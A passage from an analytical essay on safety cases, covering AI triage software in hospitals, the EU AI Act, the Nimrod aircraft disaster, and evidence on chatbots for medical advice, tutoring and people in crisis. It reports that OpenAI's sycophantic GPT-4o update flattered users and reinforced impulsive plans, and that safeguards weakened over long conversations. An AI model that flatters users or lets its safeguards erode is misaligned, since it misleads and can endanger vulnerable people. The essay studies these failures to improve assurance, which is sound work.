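The NHS standards cover only two of the three organizations. DCB0129 applies to the company, as the product's manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital. The developer supplies a component and has no matching duty to write a safety case that the company can use, and Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently offer one. The company would have to discover for itself that the model handles incomplete histories poorly.

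### When the model changes

Suppose the developer now releases a new model and announces that it will withdraw the old one in 90 days. The new model makes half as many mistakes on the developer's tests, and the company gets the same result when it repeats its own tests.

The hospital then repeats its exercise, and its nurses correct a much smaller share of the wrong suggestions than before. They had used the new version in a short pilot, found it nearly always right, and begun checking less carefully.

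| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients whom the software rates too low | 4% | 2% |
| Share of these mistakes that nurses correct | 75% | 40% |
| Seriously ill patients whose rating stays too low | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Number per 5,000 seriously ill patients | 50 | 60 |

The better model has made the service slightly worse. Nurses would have to correct at least half of the new model's mistakes to keep the total from rising. The developer and the company could not have learned this by testing only the software. The hospital had changed nothing itself, and it learned this only because it repeated a test of its nurses.

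The hospital could, for example, have nurses choose a level before they see the software's suggestion, or have the software show its reasons so that mistakes are easier to spot. Each remedy needs another exercise, and both the change and the exercise must be finished within 90 days. Otherwise, the hospital must either switch the product off or run it on a model without good evidence of how its nurses work with it.

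NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter about AI scribes that the head of the MHRA also signed, told hospital boards that their contracts should let them manage risks "at AI model update milestones". Such a right binds the company that sells the product, but it does little good unless the model's developer has promised that company to keep the old version running.

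The hospital also has to watch for problems after the change. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop on language models in health care, where participants wanted manufacturers to monitor the model, its instructions and the clinical results together. They thought patients might not notice when a product went beyond its purpose, and suggested the health system and outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors". In the triage example, a nurse who sees the software underrate chest pain three times in a week should have a quick way to report it, and the report has to reach the developer if the fault lies in the model.

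If 100 hospitals use the product and the developer changes the model four times a year, this comes to 400 exercises a year. The company could reduce that number by following the railway's generic application case. It would run the exercise at ten varied hospitals and state the conditions under which the results hold, such as a maximum number of patients per nurse. Instead of repeating the exercise, other hospitals would show that they meet those conditions. Each would also have to check a sample of its own results, because hospitals can differ as widely as they did in the infusion study by Lyons and colleagues.

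### What the EU AI Act asks of each organization

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the AI law closest to this arrangement. It would not apply to the English hospital, so suppose a public hospital in Dublin buys the same triage product. Under the Act, the developer is a "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company is a "provider" of a high-risk system, and the hospital is a "deployer".

| Organization | Main duties | Start |
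|---|---|---|
| Developer | Document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025 |
| Company | Manage risks, test the system, write instructions for use, and monitor the system after sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, give oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |

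The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, the developer has duties under the Act, but the company and the hospital do not have the matching duties for high-risk systems. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

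A voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their own duties. Signatories with the most capable models agree to send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report must describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, explain why the systemic risks are acceptable, and state what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. If the model's use changes materially, the developer may have to update the report. The report is close to a safety case, and expected use is part of its argument.

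But the report is meant to address large-scale systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, not a triage product that underrates chest pain. "Expected use" is also only a description. A developer could truthfully write that it expects hospitals to have a nurse supervise the model, but this statement would not oblige anyone to provide one.

Evidence also gets lost between the developer and the company. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, not to customers. The company receives different documents, which must help it understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents the Act sets for these documents include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy and technical instructions for connecting the model, but not safety test results. The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in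 writing on the information and help the maker needs. A large company could use this requirement to obtain the developer's test results on incomplete case histories, but a small one that buys access on standard terms has little power to insist on them.

The next gap is between the company and the hospital. The company's instructions must describe the human oversight the system needs, and the hospital must follow them. As a public body, the hospital must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, include in that assessment how it will arrange human oversight, and notify the authorities of the results. Neither duty requires the hospital to test whether its nurses catch mistakes, and nobody has to compare its arrangements with the company's instructions one by one, as a railway project team does with application conditions. If the new model were introduced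 in Dublin and the nurses there also began to correct 40 per cent of its mistakes instead of 75, everyone's documents could still be in order, and the change would go unnoticed unless the company's or the hospital's monitoring happened to detect it.

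## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that involved the operator and failed

The maker, the operator and an independent adviser all worked on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. Eighteen months after they finished it, a Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air from a tanker aircraft. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received a fire warning and a warning of smoke or hydraulic mist. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, described the crew's last minutes to an oil industry conference in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

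*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report for the government, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct, in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. Engineers had created the danger in stages, fitting the first duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

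### A hazard on the list

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team that managed the Nimrod fleet supervised BAE's work and carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

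BAE's list of hazards included the one that probably destroyed XV230, fire from the hot-air duct (H73). BAE had not assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40 per cent were open and 30 per cent unclassified, and for many of them BAE recommended only "further work". Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately hid the scale of these gaps from the MOD at handover meetings in 2004.

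The MOD and QinetiQ could have found the gaps by reading the reports. But the MOD team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The MOD team then dealt with the open hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call".

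He traced the failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Since people already assumed the safety case's main claim was true, the work to support it seemed a formality. But from the late 1990s, the RAF used its Nimrods more heavily, and they were becoming older and harder to maintain, so their earlier record could not show that they were safe under those conditions.

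In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

### Which part of the operator took part

Managers represented the operator in this work. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

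This problem had come up before, when Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A senior railway inspector told him that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Managers told him they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' contributions were.

The crews and engineers at Kinloss could have told BAE how refuelling worked in practice and where fuel leaked. But they might not have warned of the danger, because Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s and people had come to treat this as normal. Front-line staff can supply facts that the people writing a safety case lack, but someone else may be better placed to notice that a familiar fact is dangerous.

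The MOD's managers were also under pressure to cut costs, which no procedure would have revealed. Their part of the ministry had a target of cutting costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The team responsible for the Nimrod had a safety management plan but did not follow it.

Haddon-Cave recommended that crews and maintenance staff have a major role in future safety cases, and that the MOD stop outsourcing the cases to industry. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. That December, he welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military airworthiness.

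### Whether safety cases encourage bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it affects honest authors too. For example, an engineer who has to show that a kettle switches itself off may run the standard test and record a pass. If she had to find out how the switch could fail, she might try the kettle with the lid open or with limescale on the sensor. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which sets Leveson's criticisms beside Haddon-Cave's, therefore asks safety case authors to consider why their system may be unsafe.

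Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection, but reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Peter Wilkinson, who helped set up the offshore safety regimes in Britain and Australia, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees about confirmation bias and says it is why both countries rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator and too much to the Nimrod safety case, which he considers a seriously flawed version of the method.

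Wilkinson also disputes her statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He says that she gives no source and that the North Sea figures do not support it. But he concedes that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to measure the effect of safety cases on them. His best evidence is a 2003 literature review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how hazards were identified and controlled. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically.

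Good intentions are probably not enough to keep confirmation bias out of a safety case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without it. The usual remedies are to start from an analysis of hazards and to have an independent person challenge the result. The Nimrod safety case had both only in name. A challenge is useful only if the challenger reads the evidence and can refuse approval without suffering for it.

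### The same dispute about AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases for frontier AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort people's beliefs about risk. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that he has described safety cases done badly, because a proper one is built from hazard analysis and evidence gathered throughout development. They agree that a case written to justify a finished model could become "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's phrase for reassuring documents that do nothing to reduce risk.

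Their answer is right about the order of the work, but BAE had listed hazard H73 long before the safety case was complete. The failure came when people had to decide what to do about it. Greenblatt's alternative has a similar weakness, because more evidence about the Nimrod would not have helped if nobody read it. A company deciding whether to release a model also still needs an argument about how much evidence is enough.

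One way to combine the two positions would be to have a second team write the best argument against release, and to give whoever makes the decision both that argument and the safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues briefly suggest reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the MOD has considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a weak objection to a second team, because Haddon-Cave's risk case was a shorter safety case with a new name and a different emphasis, and the MOD's decision to reject it is little evidence about whether an opposing argument would help.

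The second team would also need protection from pressure to sign off. If its members reported to the executive who wants to launch the model, they would be in much the same position as an adviser whose client wants approval.

### Hospital teams that wrote their own cases

If outsiders know too little about the work, the people who do it could write the safety case themselves. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines hospital teams that tried this. The teams took part in Safer Clinical Systems, a programme funded by the Health Foundation, a British charity, between 2011 and 2016. The health service's software standards call for a safety case about a product, but these teams wrote about a whole process of care, such as prescribing for newly admitted patients or handing patients over to the night staff. They presented their cases to senior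 managers at their own hospitals, and no regulator was involved.

The study covered nine sites, mostly in England. The researchers conducted 143 interviews, 15 of them with executives or board members, and spent more than 850 hours observing the work. They also analysed the 13 safety cases the teams produced. One more team should have written a case but did not manage to.

The search for hazards was useful. The typical case listed 22 hazards, and one team found 99 ways in which its process could fail. One participant who had worked in the hospital for years was surprised by what colleagues actually did. But none of the 13 cases contained an unambiguous claim of safety supported by a strong argument. Some teams listed their activities instead of making a claim. Others claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not always support.

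The teams had little experience of writing such arguments, and they lacked the power to remove many of the hazards they found. A ward team cannot hire more nurses or make two computer systems exchange data. Even the hospital's board could not solve some problems, such as finding care elsewhere for patients who were ready to leave. Boards also had to choose between preventing harm that a team had predicted and dealing with problems that had already hurt patients. One senior leader compared this to councils that pay for a pedestrian crossing only after somebody has died.

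The same difficulty would affect conditions of use for AI, such as the nurse's check in the triage example. The manager who receives the condition may have no power to meet it. Unless she can refuse to switch the product on, she is likely to describe the staffing policy and hope that it satisfies the condition.

The hospital teams mostly avoided the error that Leveson describes, and one told its board that its processes were unsafe. Their incentives may explain this. Unlike BAE, which wrote the Nimrod case, they had no customer waiting for a favourable answer, and several hoped that bad news would bring them attention and money. Such hopes could also lead a team to exaggerate problems. An AI company that needs a safety case before it can launch a product has incentives more like BAE's, even if its own staff write the case.

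In 2016, an earlier review by Mark Sujan and colleagues examined how six British industries used safety cases and what health care could learn from them. Liberati and colleagues report that the review concluded hospitals could benefit from using safety cases to understand and explain their current risks, despite the differences in regulation. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the review also criticised the lack of guidance on constructing an effective argument. The hospital study is consistent with both points, since the teams came to understand their risks better but struggled to turn that knowledge into an argument. Neither study shows that safety cases reduce harm to patients.

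### Telling a supported claim from a description of policies

The Nimrod team's safety management plan described what the team was supposed to do, but checking whether the team did it would have required other evidence. A former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. The table gives invented examples of the difference between evidence of what was planned and evidence of what was done.

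| Description of a policy | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| An independent adviser reviews every hazard report. | The adviser rejected 9 of 60 reports, and the authors corrected all nine before approval. |
| Maintenance staff contribute to the safety case. | Maintenance staff added four hazards that the designers had missed. |
| The company assesses and controls all hazards. | The company has closed 52 of 60 hazards. A named manager accepted each of the other eight and gave reasons. |
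| Trained staff review conversations that the software flags. | Staff recognized 46 of 50 dangerous conversations that testers had mixed in with harmless ones. |

Each claim on the right gives a result that could have been worse. If the staff had recognized only 20 of the 50 dangerous conversations, the company would have had to report that or leave it out, and a reviewer could ask for the missing result. A reviewer should also ask to see the adviser's objections. If there are none, the work may be excellent or the adviser may not have read it.

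Unresolved hazards are a good sign if the safety case lists them and records who accepted them. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, about diagrams that state that all identified hazards are under control and refer the reader to the hazard log for details. The log may be less reassuring, as BAE's reports would have been.

The reviewer also needs to know when and under what conditions the organization collected its evidence. In 1998, a report on the Nimrod fleet warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and years of cuts and reorganization followed. Even good evidence about the team's work in 1998 would have been a poor guide to its work in 2004. A claim that staff recognize 46 of 50 dangerous conversations should therefore include how many conversations each person reviewed per hour, and the company should repeat the test if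 it cuts the team or the workload rises.

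## Chatbots used by the public: medical advice, tutoring and people in distress

Nurses, signallers and aircrew are trained on the systems they use, and their organizations can test how well they use them. Users of a public chatbot have no such training, and most decide alone what to do with an answer. Tests of the model would be enough for a safety case if they predicted what happens when these people use it in good faith. (The frontier templates cover deliberate misuse.) Researchers have checked whether the tests predict this for medical questions and schoolwork. There is less evidence about people in a mental health crisis, and most of it comes from the chatbot companies.

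### Medical advice with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the same large language models (LLMs) alone and with people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering, which for a headache might include meningitis or bleeding around the brain.

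Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults in an online study to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often the correct medical conditions were identified at each step from the model to the user's answer, averaged over the three models.

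| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario and answers | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one while talking with a participant | 68.6% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | Below 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points were lost because the model did not identify in conversation what it could have worked out from the full scenario. At least another 34 points were lost after the right condition had appeared on the participant's screen. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones.

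The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group would have. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with 43 per cent of answers correct overall. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

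Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, as the pharmacy's customer did when she failed to mention warfarin. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

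The trial is an imperfect guide to real patients. Participants received £2.25 and were not ill, so they may have taken less care than someone with a real headache, although fear and pain could make real patients worse at describing symptoms. The models working alone had an advantage because doctors had written down every relevant fact for them. A patient at home has nobody to do that, so the score of a model working alone is a poor basis for a claim about patients.

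Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict the results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions on the same medical topics, and found several cases in which a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users gave correct answers. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and their success in a given scenario was unrelated to people's. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

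### What newer models could change

Current models are much more capable than those of 2024, so the trial's percentages do not belong in a safety case for a model released today. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether their users will do better too. More medical knowledge could have raised the score in the first line of the table only slightly, because the old models already scored 95 per cent. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could raise the second score a lot, and one that explained clearly which of its suggestions mattered most could raise the third. These would be improvements to the model, but the developer would need new participants to measure them.

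People sometimes make good use of what a model can offer. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial did, but they were specialists doing one familiar task in a service designed around it.

A developer might claim only that people who use its chatbot choose the right level of care as often as people who search the internet. The Oxford trial found no significant difference, but that does not show that the two groups did equally well. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference between one model's users and the control group is between five and six percentage points, so a chatbot could have made people choose correctly five percentage points less often without the trial detecting it. Among a million people with a medical problem, that would be 50,000 more wrong choices. To support the claim, the developer would have to decide in advance how large a difference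 it could tolerate, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

### Tutoring in ordinary classes

*StudentBench* (2026) used this kind of test for tutoring. It compared AI with human tutors for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, and found their students' gains equivalent to within 0.25 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.25 typically moves a mid-ranked student to about the 60th percentile. Such an experiment ensures that the tutoring takes place. Three trials reported in 2026 examined what happens in schools and universities, where students may not receive the tutoring.

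Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly replies with questions and seldom gives solutions. All the teachers had five to six hours of training. In a typical lesson with Gemini, the teacher set the objective, pupils worked in pairs with the model, and the class then discussed what they learned. After eight weeks, the classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on tests that an outside firm wrote and ran. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

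Google was evaluating its own product, but its report calls the intervention "not a technological fix" and describes the teachers' contribution as essential. The control classes had no comparable devices or paired work with an AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the lessons built around it. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reported that the share of requests for ready-made solutions fell from 25 per cent in the first week to 10 per cent in the last, a change that a single session would have missed.

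*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed remedial mathematics classes in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some year groups, chosen at random, practised on the website Khan Academy and could use or ignore its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the others had their usual remedial lessons. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

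Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the researchers detected no change in how much pupils wrote. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for any keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

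The third trial took place at the University of Maryland, which had developed an assistant based on GPT-4o. According to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), the provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave it to 15 of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students between them. Where they could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

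These effects are large for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those used it in a single session. The estimated fall in grades across all the courses was 0.29 standard deviations. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 3 per cent of the class. A fall that large is hard to believe, given how little many of them used the assistant.

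Some of the effect could have reached other students, for example if instructors put less work into their course pages because they expected the assistant to help. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or marking could also explain much of the result. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant harmed learning, but good evidence that students may not use a tutor they are offered.

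Bartanen also doubts that "tutoring" is the right word. By default, the assistant answered students' questions directly. It also had a tutoring mode that guided them towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term. Tests of that mode would have covered a version of the assistant that hardly anyone at the university was using.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
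|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in remedial mathematics, grades 6 to 8 | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| **Organization** | Teachers planned lessons around the AI | Pupils could consult the AI during daily practice | Instructors made the AI available, and its use was optional |
| **Use** | 69% of pupils reached the planned 12 hours | The median pupil sent messages on a third of practice days | About 15% of students used it at least once |
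| **Comparison** | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| **Measure** | Independent mathematics test | School district's mathematics test | Course grades |
| **Result (standard deviations)** | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

The trials in the table differ in the product, the age of the students, the alternative it was compared with and the measure of success. A standard deviation of course grades in Maryland, for example, is not the same amount of learning as one on a mathematics test in Sierra Leone. The table also does not prove that AI tutors work when teachers take charge, because no trial compared two ways of organizing the use of a single product.

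A larger trial published in November 2026 supports the idea but does not settle it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI tools for their own classes, with technical help. Randomly chosen classes used the tools immediately, and the others used them a term later. Among about 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their classes, and contrast this approach with tools imposed by a central office or research team. However, no class received a centrally designed tool, and instructors who build their own tools may also put more effort into getting students to use them.

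In a safety case, the trials are most useful for setting conditions of use. Google could tell schools that its evidence applies where trained teachers plan the lessons and pupils spend about 12 hours with the tool over eight weeks. A school that only gives pupils a login would then know that it falls outside those conditions and needs its own results.

### People in distress

Most of what is known about how chatbots affect people in distress comes from the companies' records of conversations, because it would be hard to justify a trial that exposed suicidal people to a chatbot that might respond badly. Tutoring is easier to test, since a school can set an exam and compare classes.

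OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* that the shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

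In September 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the shares were still the same, they would now correspond to

*0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1.8 million people* with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and

*0.0007 × 1,200,000,000 = 840,000 people* with signs of psychosis or mania.

This is only an illustration, because the shares and the number of users come from different years. The shares are also uncertain, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them a lot because what it measures is so rare. For example, if its software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those false alarms would make up 0.10 of the 0.15 per cent. If the software missed many people in danger, the estimate would be too low. Even so, the figures show that people in crisis are among ChatGPT's expected users, so a safety case cannot treat them as an exception. The figures don't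 show that ChatGPT causes distress, since any group of a billion people includes many who are suicidal.

A company can collect evidence from users and still miss a danger to them, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the results of its usual tests had looked good and that users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

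Approval was the wrong thing to measure. A pump maker watches whether nurses set the correct dose, because asking whether they enjoyed using the pump would reveal little about safety. The trial at 19 universities also suggests that approval can fail to reflect outcomes, since exam scores rose without a detectable change in student satisfaction.

Short tests also leave out how long users' conversations last. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over a long exchange. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. Such a model would pass a test in which only its reply to a single question is graded. The developer has to find out how long distressed people talk to the chatbot and test conversations of that length.

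OpenAI then changed the model and the service around it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that the company had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer. It also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add a trusted contact. By October, OpenAI had widened access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

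OpenAI reported large improvements from the new version of its default model, GPT-5. The first three rows of the table show the share of responses that met the company's own standard in difficult test conversations.

| Test conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |
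| Long conversations, chosen because failure was likely | Not given | Over 95% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the 9 per cent failure rate on suicide and self-harm does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9 per cent of suicidal people. In real conversations on that subject, the company estimated that the rate of failures to meet its standard had fallen by 65 per cent. The number of people affected would fall by less if the service grew. With 50 per cent more users and nothing else changed, there would be 0.35 × 1.5, or about 53 per cent, as many failures as before.

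All these results concern what the model writes. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI define and judge good answers, which makes the standard more credible, but the figures do not show whether anybody called the helpline. In the Oxford trial, people's answers left out about half of the correct suggestions that had appeared in their conversations. A company could learn more by asking consenting users a few days later whether they had contacted anyone, though the people in the worst condition might be the least likely to reply.

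Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

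These are allegations, and the courts may reject them, but both sides make testable claims about users. OpenAI's protections for teenagers work only if it recognizes which users are teenagers. A safety case could report how many 15-year-olds in a sample the system classified as adults, and what happened in their conversations afterwards.

### Failure rates among a billion users

Suppose each of the 1.8 million people in the illustration has one conversation a week in which the chatbot could give a dangerous answer. The table shows how many dangerous answers it would give at different failure rates. The last column, calculated as for the infusion pumps, shows how many tests without a failure it would take to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below the one listed. For rare failures, this is about 3 divided by the failure rate.

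| Failure rate | Dangerous answers a week | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 180 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 | About 3 million |

Software can generate three million test conversations, but they have to resemble those of real people in distress, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial. The dangerous answers also have to be recognized. If the grading software catches only half of them, the developer needs six million clean tests instead of three million. Clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the standard is too imprecise for such fine measurements.

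A developer could use real conversations instead. The full service would supply 1.8 million relevant conversations a week and reach three million in under two weeks, but by then any failures would already have reached people. A cautious developer might first release the model to 1 per cent of users. That would provide 18,000 relevant conversations a week, so collecting three million would take more than three years. Four weeks without a failure would support a claim that the model fails in fewer than one in 24,000 of these conversations, if the company could detect every failure.

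Before a full release, a developer can realistically support a claim only about failures common enough to appear in thousands or tens of thousands of conversations, and it has to say what it will do about rarer ones. One option is a safeguard that does not depend on the model's reply. For example, separate software could detect signs of danger and display a crisis line in the chat window. The developer would have to test how often that software misses someone in danger, and whether it tends to miss the same people as the model.

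### Two ways to reach the same model

The instructions, searches and warnings that a developer adds to its own chatbot protect only the people who use that chatbot. Many companies connect their own software directly to the model through a developer interface, where these protections may be missing.

A dispute over election information shows why a safety case has to specify the interface. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and four in ten use them to search for information, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. Voting rules differ from state to state and can change shortly before an election. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers about how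 to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

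If Anthropic is right, the result has little bearing on people who use Claude on its website, but it matters to a newspaper or local council that builds a voting guide on the model. Such an operator might assume that the safeguards come with the model, so Anthropic would need to tell it which ones are missing and require it to replace them as a condition of use. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards on the website did little to prevent wrong answers, and a safety case should not rely on them for this purpose.

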